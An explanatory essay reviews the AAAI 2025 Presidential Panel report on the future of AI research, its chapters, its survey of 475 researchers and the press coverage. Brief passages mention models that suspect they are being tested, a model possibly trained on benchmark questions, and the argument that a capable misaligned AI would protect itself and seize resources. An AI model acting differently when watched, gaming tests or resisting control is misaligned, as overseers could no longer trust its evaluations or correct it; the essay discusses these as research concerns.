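# The AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel Report on the Future of AI Research

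## Who wrote the report and how it was made

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report on the state of AI research and its unsolved problems. A panel of 25 researchers wrote it. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, chaired the panel and announced the report at the association's annual conference as she was leaving office (Smith, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

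AAAI is a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1979. The first A in its name used to stand for "American". It runs conferences, publishes their proceedings and a quarterly magazine, and awards grants and scholarships. It also aims to guide "research planners and funders" on where the field is heading, which is roughly what the 2025 panel set out to do.

Much of the panel's discussion concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Training and running LLMs takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers have improved LLMs largely by scaling, which means using more compute, more data and larger models. Frontier models are the most capable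 models at a given time, and large companies train nearly all of them.

### Why Rossi convened a panel

In her introduction to the AAAI report, Rossi writes that research on algorithms and software increasingly depends on dedicated hardware, especially GPUs. Companies can supply that hardware more easily than universities can, so more researchers now work in companies. Rossi thinks this calls into question the role of academic research and the ability of universities to keep students and recruit faculty. Because people now use AI in daily life, she wants AI researchers to work with psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and economists. She also notes that researchers are paying more attention to behaviours that emerge in AI systems and less to properties that engineers designed and validated, which makes careful testing more important.

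Rossi also lists changes in how research reaches other people. Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, is struggling to keep up with the number of papers and the speed of the work, and many researchers now release papers without waiting for it. News outlets and social media carry contradictory accounts of what AI can do. Companies and countries are competing to lead, and she fears this may limit access to results and infrastructure and hinder international governance.

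Meredith Ellison, AAAI's executive director, worked with Rossi to choose the topics and panel members. She explained the timing in Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), saying that AI was a hot topic in the media again and it seemed a good moment to point out how much research remained to do.

Rossi's remark about peer review can be checked against AAAI's own conference, which received 15,532 submissions for 2025 and 30,948 for 2026, according to its opening-ceremony slides (AAAI, 2026). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the organisers had to recruit and oversee more than 28,000 committee members for the 2026 conference, nearly three times the previous year's number. They also tried out an AI reviewer, which gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track one clearly labelled review, without a score or recommendation,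 in addition to the human ones. Surveyed authors and reviewers were lukewarm to mildly positive about whether such reviews were useful or would be in future, with average answers between +0.33 and +0.56 on a scale from −2 to +2.

Some of the growth may be due to location, since the 2026 conference, in Singapore, was AAAI's first in Asia. AAAI counted 18,453 authors from China and 3,051 from the United States. Whatever the cause, the organisers had to find the reviewers, and doubling in a year put the conference under the kind of strain Rossi described.

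### Who was in the room

Rossi invited 24 researchers to join her, and the group worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. They agreed on the report's structure and topics together. The whole panel held monthly calls and met in person once, for a full day in January 2025. Each chapter's team also held its own calls. Fifteen other specialists each contributed to one chapter. AAAI's office also surveyed the association's community, and 475 people responded.

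Readers have sometimes confused the researchers who wrote the report with the hundreds who only answered questions for it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* opens by attributing a finding to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, although its next paragraph correctly says that 24 researchers put the report together.

Of the 25 panel members, 21 gave a university as an affiliation. One of them, Peter Stone, listed Sony AI as well as the University of Texas at Austin. The other four were Rossi, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research and Karen Myers of SRI International, a research institute. Google and NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, were represented only among the fifteen contributors. Bill Dally of NVIDIA and Norm Jouppi of Google worked on the hardware chapter. Peter Norvig of Google worked on the chapter about artificial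 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks.

The panel was senior: eight of the 25 members, including Rossi, had served as AAAI president since 2005, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford is now president-elect. Several made their names in parts of AI much older than LLMs: Rodney Brooks in robotics, Eugene Freuder in constraint programming (software that finds solutions satisfying a set of stated conditions), and Wooldridge in systems of several interacting programs. People with that background have seen the field over-promise before, and they know methods that a newcomer might never have encountered. They may also be inclined to think those methods still matter, which could influence how the panel compares them with LLMs.

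I think two absences from the list of names matter more than its tilt towards universities, though the panel may have consulted people it did not list.

No panel member or contributor is from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies that build frontier models, so most of the panel judged those models from outside. None of them lists an affiliation in China, although one chapter covers geopolitics and Chinese authors far outnumber all others at AAAI's conference.

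### Seventeen chapters, few recommendations

The first six chapters cover reasoning, factuality and trustworthiness, agents (programs that act with some autonomy), evaluation, ethics and safety, and embodied AI (AI in physical bodies such as robots). The next six cover cognitive science, hardware, social good, sustainability, scientific discovery and AGI. The last five cover the research field and its wider context: how public perception of AI compares with reality, the diversity of research approaches, research outside the AI community, the role of academia, and geopolitics.

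Each chapter opens with a short list of main takeaways, followed by the topic's history, its current state and trends, the research challenges, and a summary of survey respondents' opinions. Rossi explains that the panel kept the writing non-technical so that policymakers, funding agencies, journalists and the general public could read it.

Small teams led the work. Three people chaired the chapter on reasoning, while Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia was the sole chair of the chapter on factuality. The other members could discuss and comment on drafts, but Rossi's introduction doesn't mention a vote or any procedure for recording dissent. A sentence in a chapter is therefore good evidence of what its chairs believed, but weaker evidence of what all 25 members believed. A notice at the front of the report describes the findings as "opinions of the panel members" and distinguishes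 them from the views of the members' employers.

The report mostly offers open questions instead of numbered recommendations. The chairs of the reasoning chapter list about ten, from "What exactly is 'reasoning'?" to whether anyone can trust an LLM's reasoning. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, wrote nearly all of their research challenges as questions, such as whether academic researchers need much larger compute budgets and what early signs might show that AI systems are escaping human control. The agents chapter has three short assignments for researchers. Myers, who chaired the chapter on evaluation, comes closer to a demand when she calls for a "science of evaluation", but she doesn't specify a budget, a deadline or who should pay for it.

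This suits a panel whose members worked in very different parts of the field, because they can agree that a question is open without agreeing on the answer. It is less helpful to funders, who learn what specialists consider unsolved but still have to decide which of the seventeen topics to fund first.

### Earlier attempts to look ahead

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) went further in that direction. It came out of a community effort to set research priorities, which included three workshops on core technical areas, and it has one chapter for major findings and another for recommendations. It was written for one country, which makes it easier to say who should act. The 2025 panel had members in the United States, Canada, Europe, Japan and South Korea, and no single government to address.

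AAAI had convened a presidential panel on the future of AI once before, in 2008–09. Horvitz, then the association's president, commissioned it and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. It had a narrower subject, the long-term effects of AI on society, including the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described three subgroups, on long-term concerns, shorter-term challenges, and ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and phone, the members met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

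Members of that first panel were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on long-term concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Even so, the panel saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Horvitz and Selman added that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

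In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the first panel had felt "no high urgency for immediate action", but reported that five years afterwards a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. In 2025 Conitzer and Russell wrote of "at least some lines of futuristic thought no longer being futuristic". Neither of them belonged to the first panel, so some of the contrast may come from a change of authors. But seven people, including Horvitz and Selman, sat on both panels, according to the membership list that AAAI keeps online. The speed with which opinion changed after the first panel is a reason for caution about the 2025 report, which also rests on experienced researchers' careful judgement of where AI is going.

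Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces the study of that name back to the first panel. The study still publishes a report every five years. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American body promoting computing research, held roundtables with AAAI Fellows during and shortly after the conference at which Rossi announced the 2025 panel's report. The resulting publication, CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), describes itself as a complement to the panel's work.

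### After publication

AAAI has continued the project with public discussions of selected chapters. According to UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the first was a free webinar on AGI on 16 June 2025, with Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University as speakers and Rossi as moderator. AIhub, a website about AI research, began posting videos of the series that December with *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). Discussions of public perception, reasoning, sustainability, agents and factuality followed between January and July 2026.

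The later discussions included people who had not worked on the report. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Kartik Talamadupula of Oracle as speakers in the discussion on agents, alongside Wooldridge, who had co-chaired the chapter. They discussed what is really different about agents built on LLMs and how to govern them.

On 21 July 2026 AIhub posted a discussion about scientific integrity, which is not one of the report's seventeen chapter topics. Smith says it covers duplicate submissions that authors disguise by having an LLM rewrite them, the spread of poor AI-generated research, and the tools that AAAI's 2026 conference used to catch such papers. The conference organisers had rejected 156 dual submissions. Software flagged similar titles and abstracts, an LLM checked the matches, and three people verified each case. Two months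 before AIhub's post, Ellison told Association Adviser that the report "is not finished" and that AAAI planned to add chapters in the coming months.

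## The panel's judgement on reasoning, factuality, agents, evaluation and safety

LLMs often give good answers, but nobody can guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Much of the panel's first five chapters addresses this problem. They discuss how to restore guarantees, reduce false statements, run models in groups and test them, and what harm the models could do.

### Reasoning

Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati chaired the reasoning chapter and based it on the difference between formal and plausible reasoning. Suppose either Ann or Ben will be the doctor on duty at a clinic on Monday, and Ben is abroad all week. Concluding that Ann will be on duty is formal reasoning, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A receptionist who knows only that Ann usually works Mondays might reach the same conclusion by plausible reasoning, but would be wrong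 in the weeks when Ann swaps her shift.

AI researchers worked on both kinds from early on but came to favour the formal kind, partly because people find it hard and could use the help. One result was the SAT (satisfiability) solver. A user gives it a list of conditions built from true-or-false statements, and it either finds a way to meet them all or proves that none exists. SMT solvers extend the method to conditions involving arithmetic and other kinds of data. Engineers use solvers on large problems, such as verifying chip designs and checking the safety of communications protocols.

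LLMs reason plausibly, using patterns of argument learned from their training text. The chairs call the results "quite remarkable" but note that they come without guarantees. They want to restore guarantees for AI that works on its own in safety-critical settings, either by building them in from the start or by checking the output afterwards. They see promise in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning (applying fixed rules to explicit statements). They leave open whether LLMs could eventually replace symbolic reasoning altogether.

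In 2026 several groups tried this combination on a large scale. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme case, the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents as they rewrote it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks the logic, accepts or rejects each piece of proof an agent proposes, so the agents can make mistakes without wrong steps entering the proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the finished version has 43.1 million lines and that the kernel checked every logical step.

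This is close to what the chairs had asked for, and the formal half of the system provides the guarantee. The project also helped check human work, exposing 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof that someone had to resolve. The most substantial were related to the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

The chapter's caution about LLMs has held up less well. The chairs wanted more research to guarantee the depth of LLM reasoning as well as its correctness, and the 2026 projects produced very deep reasoning. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system built by a team led from Tsinghua University. By August it had formalised four theorems on the way to the classification, one of which had previously taken 15 people six years. Its longest chain of statements, each depending on the one before, had 458 levels. An unchecked reasoner that got each level right 99% of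 the time would have about a 1% chance of getting through all of them. The system therefore needed both the checker and a model good enough to keep supplying steps that passed.

Zhou Yuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, told Han that a complete formal check of the classification was still a very long way off. Han's article appeared on 3 September, and Axiom released its complete version on 26 October. Axiom then formalised the Stacks Project, an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,500 pages, as it announced in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

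A proof checker helps only where people can state a claim formally, and someone still has to check that the formal version keeps the original meaning. Han lists faithfulness to the source texts among the Tsinghua team's main difficulties, and their system stops and passes doubtful cases to a person. Mathematics is unusually well suited to formal checking, whereas a proof checker cannot verify a medical diagnosis. The chairs also ask what kinds of reasoning would help doctors and lawyers.

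Hoos and Kambhampati returned to the subject in a video discussion that Rossi moderated and AIhub posted in January 2026. According to Smith, the topics included planning, guarantees and why AI models shouldn't imitate human reasoning. The chapter had asked how computers could better simulate human reasoning, but Axiom's 43.1 million lines suggest that imitation isn't always necessary, since no mathematician would write a proof that way.

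### Factuality

In the factuality chapter, Henry Kautz defines an AI system as factual if it does not output false statements. A system that never answered anything would meet this definition, which complicates efforts to measure factuality. Trustworthiness also includes whether people can understand a system, whether it can handle small changes in its data, and whether it respects human values.

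Kautz traces the problem to the way LLMs remember. They don't look facts up in a fixed store. They rebuild them from scattered traces, and sometimes they rebuild something that was never there, which researchers call a hallucination. He describes several remedies:

- **Fine-tuning** means training a model further after its main training, either on documents from a particular field or on people's ratings of its answers. Paying thousands of raters is expensive, and Kautz calls this a major bottleneck.
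- **Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)** adds a search step. Software finds relevant documents, and the model writes its answer from them. If it searches the whole web, errors and even satirical stories can end up in the answer.
- **Rule checking** requires someone to write down constraints on acceptable answers, for example that a refund can't exceed the price paid. Software then discards any answer that breaks them.
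- **Chain-of-thought** prompting breaks a question into smaller steps, and often asks the model to look back over its tentative conclusions for hallucinations.

Rule checking comes closest to what the reasoning chairs wanted because the check doesn't depend on the model, whereas in chain-of-thought the same unreliable model does the checking.

Kautz's evidence that factuality was "far from solved" came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. He wrote that, as of December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half correctly. He credited SimpleQA to Google, but OpenAI made it. His own reference list cites *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), all of whom worked at OpenAI. Google did produce a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, but *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) came out six months after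 the panel's report and credits OpenAI with the original.

The "fewer than half" figure was accurate, but it is a poor guide to how often models were wrong in ordinary use. SimpleQA's 4,326 questions include only ones that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong when the question writers tested them. The results also depend on how willing a model is to guess, as the scores of three models tested by Wei and colleagues show.

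| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also gave many more wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that one way to account for this is to give a correct answer 1 point, an unattempted question 0 and a wrong answer −*p*, with a larger *p* where mistakes do more damage. If *p* is 1, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher.

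Models have improved a great deal since then. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests only what a model remembers without tools, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a separate set of Google tests, Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory and 55% fewer when it could search, which fits Kautz's view that retrieval helps. Still, no model Google DeepMind tested reached 70% on the full set of tests.

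Hallucination rates have fallen as well. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2025 the lowest rate it found was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4.2%, among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis had revised the questions in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 45% condition matters because a model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, scored 1% on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard.

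Public mistakes have not decreased as models have improved. Voss writes that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases with citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Lawyers probably use AI much more than they did, and some use older or cheaper models.

### Agents

Axiom's method of running dozens of agents at once has a long history. Virginia Dignum and Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the agents chapter, trace multi-agent systems to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Some of the field's founders came from robotics and wanted to combine planning, vision and learning in one agent. Others worked on distributed AI, in which several programs share information and tasks to solve a problem. By the mid-1990s researchers imagined agents that would each work for a different person. These agents would have to negotiate because people want different things, so researchers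 turned to game theory, the mathematics of interaction between self-interested parties. They studied how auctions could allocate scarce resources and how agents could form teams and share the gains.

Dignum and Wooldridge say that little of this reached practical use. They list some successes, including software that allocates security resources at American airports, and simulations of how financial trouble and disease spread. But they think the original vision, of agents that work among other agents, hasn't lived up to early expectations. They also see no clear direction or application for the field's largest area, in which several agents learn together by trial and error, and suggest it may be popular partly because the experiments are quick and cheap.

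Then LLMs revived interest in agents, and by late 2024 startups were rushing to sell them. Dignum and Wooldridge write that it is "unclear" how much the newcomers have drawn on earlier work. They also warn that turning LLMs into agents may lead to "overly complex and unnecessary architectures" and high computing costs. They prefer systems made of separate, cooperating parts, and they ask researchers to find out how LLM agents could join existing multi-agent systems without disrupting them and how these agents could improve negotiation.

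The 2026 proof projects suggest that a complicated arrangement can be worthwhile. The Tsinghua team ran independent tasks in parallel and worked out shared prerequisites only once. It made changes one at a time if they might affect the whole proof. Han reports that this was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks, although the computing may have cost more. The arrangement is close to what researchers in distributed AI had in mind.

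These agents, however, were all working toward the same proof, and Lean could settle any disagreement over whether a step was valid. They didn't face the problem that drew the field to game theory, that of agents acting for people whose interests conflict.

### Evaluation

Few AI systems produce output that can be checked as reliably as Lean checks proofs. Developers mostly rely on benchmarks, and in the evaluation chapter Karen Myers gives several reasons why good scores can mislead. The training data may contain the test questions, a problem called contamination, so that a model reproduces answers it should be working out. Developers may also tailor their systems to the test. Myers cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people target it.

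Myers's larger complaint is that benchmarks test a model by itself, while a hospital or a bank uses it as part of a system with staff, private data and legal duties. She wants evaluators to ask whether users can see why the system did something and correct it, and whether people do better work with it than without it. She also wants them to assess privacy, security and running costs. Nobody can test such general systems exhaustively, and some go on learning after release, so evaluation has to continue while they are in use. Her proposed "science of evaluation" would develop methods for this long-term monitoring and for judging the safety of agents that act in the world. It would also study trade-offs, such as when greater transparency is worth its drawbacks.

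Testers have since acted on part of her critique. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its overall index because the best models' scores were too close to the top to tell them apart. GPQA is one of the benchmarks Myers names. By October, according to Artificial Analysis, 60% of the index came from tests with private questions or withheld answers, which make contamination and deliberate gaming harder.

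Small choices by the tester can also change a result. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the research group runs Google's version of the benchmark. At first, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch added an instruction telling models that wrong answers carried no penalty, and the average share of unanswered questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores better reflect what models know, but a model can no longer score better by admitting that it doesn't know an answer. Epoch also suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on the questions.

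Real work remains a harder test than benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Only one organisation judged the results, and only on its own kind of work, but the test is much closer to what Myers asked for than another set of exam questions.

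Myers doesn't discuss what happens when a model suspects that it is being tested. Models sometimes write during tests that they suspect this. The suspicion may not change a model's behaviour, but the evaluator can no longer assume that it doesn't. Keeping the questions private doesn't help, because a model can recognise a staged situation it has never seen before.

### Ethics and safety

In the ethics and safety chapter, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell ask whether developers can deal with ethics and safety issues by evaluating a system when it is ready to deploy. They mention two alternatives, designing for safety from the start and monitoring the system in use. If models can tell a test from real use, evaluation before release becomes a weaker safeguard and the other two matter more.

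Conitzer and Russell spend most of the chapter arguing for bringing AI ethics and AI safety researchers together. They think it is misleading to associate "AI ethics" with present harms such as discrimination and "AI safety" with future ones such as human extinction, as people tend to do. A self-driving car that hits pedestrians is a safety problem today, and building something with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical now. Recommendation systems that gradually lead users into conspiracy theories raise both ethical and safety concerns.

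They explain the split partly by the field's history. AI researchers had repeatedly promised too much and lost credibility, so many learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over. The long-term group argued that people find it very hard to specify what they want, citing King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A machine more capable than its makers could therefore pursue the wrong objective, and whatever the objective, it would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Some of those concerned with present harms suspected that companies encouraged talk of long-term risks to make their products seem important and distract from damage they were already doing. Conitzer and Russell doubt that companies gain much from telling people their technology might end humanity, but they agree that present harms deserve attention.

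The best evidence that the two groups should join forces is that more capable AI has worsened existing problems and brought distant ones closer. Romance scammers can now change their faces during a live video call. Researchers generated highly toxic molecules by reversing the goal of a system built to avoid them. The two groups have also worked together before, against autonomous weapons.

But the same research may not address all the concerns the two groups share. Conitzer and Russell ask how many of these problems a single method could solve, and they don't claim to know. A technique that stops a model from pursuing unintended goals might do nothing to stop a scammer who uses the model as designed, so the groups could agree on everything in the chapter and still compete for the same money.

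The chairs, Conitzer and Russell, are both surprised and worried by the state of alignment, the effort to make AI do what people really want. Developers can now steer a model with instructions in plain English, such as telling it to prefer the response that most resembles what a wise and peaceful person would say. Conitzer and Russell note that most AI researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. It also weakens one version of the King Midas argument, because nobody has to write human values as a formula. But they call current methods "extremely brittle" and say they may not be the right approach at all. They cite no study for this, although the case for fearing misspecified goals would be much weaker if plain instructions worked reliably.

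Even if AI obeyed people perfectly, the panel sees hard questions about whose wishes should count, including those of people not yet born. The panel also asks how to stop AI from changing people's desires to make them easier to satisfy.

Developers have acted on some of the chapter's nearer-term worries. In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. These measures address people who might use a model to do harm, but they would not stop a model that had learned the wrong goals, which Conitzer and Russell think current alignment methods may not prevent.

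## What the survey of 475 researchers found and what it can show

Rossi writes that the panel wanted to include the opinion of the entire AAAI community, so each chapter ends with a summary of survey answers. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%.

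Rossi doesn't say how many people AAAI invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate, and it is hard to tell whom the 475 respondents represent. They don't look much like the people who submit papers to AAAI's conference, where Chinese authors outnumbered American ones six to one in 2026, although AAAI's membership may be more American than its conference. Only about 90 of the 475 were corporate researchers, and Rossi doesn't say how many of them worked on frontier models.

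### How many people answered each question

Each percentage is based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Several press reports miss this and treat 475 as the number behind every percentage. AAAI gives the share of respondents who answered on reasoning and on embodied AI, and the chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, gives the share for that topic.

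| Topic | Share of the 475 | Number of people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | just over 55% | about 261 | published share |
| Perception and reality | 36% | about 171 | published share |
| Agents | about 35% | about 167 | inferred |
| Ethics and safety | about 34% | about 160 | inferred |
| Embodied AI | 31% | about 147 | published share |

The two inferred numbers come from the percentages, many of which have two decimal places. For agents, 68.86%, 54.49% and 59.88% correspond to 115, 91 and 100 people out of 167. Most of the ethics and safety results similarly fit whole numbers of people out of 160.

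For a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which is 4.5 percentage points for 475 people and 7.6 points for 167. Of those who answered the question on agents, 51.5% thought that systems of several LLM agents were essential for sustainable AI. With a margin of 7.6 points, that could easily be a minority view among the researchers the sample was drawn from.

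But the formula covers only chance variation in a random sample, and these respondents chose whether to take part and which topics to answer. Suppose researchers are evenly split on a question, but those who would answer yes are three times as likely to take part. Then 75% of the answers will be yes, even if the survey invites ten times as many people.

Respondents seem to have mostly answered questions about their own fields. Of those who chose the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their research. For embodied AI, the figure was 74%, including those who called it only somewhat relevant. So although 75% of the embodied AI respondents agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, many of them were endorsing their own field. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the embodied AI chapter, and Rodney Brooks, who chaired the one on perception, both warn readers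 about this bias. Kautz is less careful in the factuality chapter, where he attributes his respondents' answers to "the AAAI community".

### Where respondents agreed with the panel

Respondents put less weight on guaranteed correctness than the chairs of the reasoning chapter did. AAAI asked which properties a process needs to count as reasoning. Among those who answered, 77.5% chose the ability to incorporate knowledge, 72.5% the ability to provide explanations, and 56.9% the use of several steps. Only 37.4%, about 98 people, chose guaranteed correctness, and 23.7% chose the use of a formal system and solver. The chairs suggest doing more to communicate the successes of formal methods. But respondents may have been using "reasoning" in its ordinary sense, since people often reason without any guarantee of being right.

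The same group still gave symbolic methods a large role. Of its members, 76.9% considered combining learning with reasoning very important, and 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. The second figure is imprecise because the form presumably offered no value between 25% and 50%; the other 38.2% all put the minimum at 25% or below. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. For example, AI agents wrote the proofs in Axiom's project and Lean's kernel checked every step, but there is no obvious way to calculate what percentage of that system was symbolic.

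Around 60% of respondents disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. Kautz's chapter opens with the much broader claim that most scientists are pessimistic about this. Models' error rates have since fallen considerably, but nobody has solved the problem, so the respondents' caution has been justified so far. Despite this caution, respondents gave new neural network architectures the most support of the six ways to improve factuality that AAAI listed, with 73% rating such research important or very important. External fact-checking tools came next, at 70%.

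The survey supported Myers's chapter on evaluation more clearly than any other. Of the respondents, 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems impedes research, and only 8% disagreed. Many had experience of evaluation, since 90% spent more than 10% of their working time on it and 30% spent more than 30%. A smaller share, 58%, expected organisations to hesitate to deploy AI until evaluation improved. Myers interprets the gap between 75% and 58% as a sign of concern that companies are rushing AI into use. She may be right, but some respondents may have thought that tests too loose for a scientific paper were good enough for a business.

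Respondents viewed agents more favourably than the chairs, Dignum and Wooldridge, who had warned that turning LLMs into agents could produce needlessly complex systems. Of the respondents, 42% rejected that criticism. On ethics and safety, 55.6% (89 people, if 160 answered) agreed with Conitzer and Russell that researchers working on short-term and long-term concerns should coordinate better.

### Hype

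Brooks's chapter on perception and reality is closer to an essay than the others. He describes cycles of hype in AI since the field got its name in 1956, some of which ended in "winters" when funding dried up. He thinks the present cycle is different because generative AI is perhaps the first AI that most people in the world have encountered, and they have no means of judging the claims made for it. The broad use of the word "AI" makes this worse. Brooks borrows a comparison from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who imagine a language in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, container ships and nuclear submarines. Almost anything said about "vehicles" would be true of only a few of them, and people talk about "AI" in much the same way.

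Hype can also waste researchers' effort. Brooks mentions social scientists who studied what other jobs truck drivers could do once self-driving trucks displaced them, but the trucks didn't arrive on schedule. He also cites the consulting firm Gartner, which plots technologies on a curve from inflated expectations through disillusionment to productive use. In November 2024, Gartner judged that generative AI had just passed its peak of hype. Brooks told Gizmodo that the curve has fitted so many technologies that people should treat current claims with caution. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but the curve can't show whether a particular claim about AI is false.

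The survey answers seem to strongly support Brooks. Of the roughly 171 people who answered, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 90% said the mismatch was hindering research. To address it, 87% wanted the community to educate the public, journalists and investors about the variety of AI techniques, and 78% wanted it to fact-check claims about AI.

Two of these results are weaker than they look. AAAI asked *in what way* the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that it was. 74% said hype was driving the direction of research, 12% said theoretical work was suffering, and 4% said fewer students were interested in academic research. The 79% result also doesn't show whether the public overestimates or underestimates AI. Brooks concludes that respondents thought perceptions were overblown. But Kautz, who sat on the same panel, could have given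 the same answer as Brooks for the opposite reason. He told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags the technology by a year or two.

The chapter also contains an arithmetic error. It reports that 59% wanted a public repository of predictions about AI, but the 40% who agreed and the 29% who strongly agreed add up to 69%.

### The AGI question and the headlines

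Most of the press coverage was about the AGI chapter's finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Gizmodo reports this as 76% of 475 respondents, but 475 is the number who took part in the survey as a whole. If turnout for the AGI questions was similar to that for the other topics, between about 150 and 260 people answered this one, and the margin of error is 6 to 8 points at most. The majority is then too large to be due to sampling error alone, but it could be due to self-selection.

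The question covered every current approach and set no date. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), an AFP news agency report, kept close to that wording, and Brookings, an American think tank, quoted it. Other outlets narrowed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% had doubts about scaling up large language models. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also narrowed the question to language models, though the article itself didn't. TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models.

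Landymore's headline, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, went furthest beyond the survey's published wording, none of which is about whether the money was well spent. A researcher could doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI and still expect them to be very profitable. Thomas Dietterich, a panel member, told Live Science that many generative AI startups would probably fail but that some seemed likely to be "wildly successful".

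The other AGI answers attracted less attention:

- Designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits was the priority for 77%, and pursuing AGI directly for 23%.
- According to TechSpot, 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it, and 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist.
- RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI.

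RTInsights also indicates that some opponents of a halt thought nobody could enforce one, which is different from thinking a halt is a bad idea. The choice between acceptable risk and AGI is also awkward, because someone who expects AGI's benefits to outweigh its risks might want it for that very reason.

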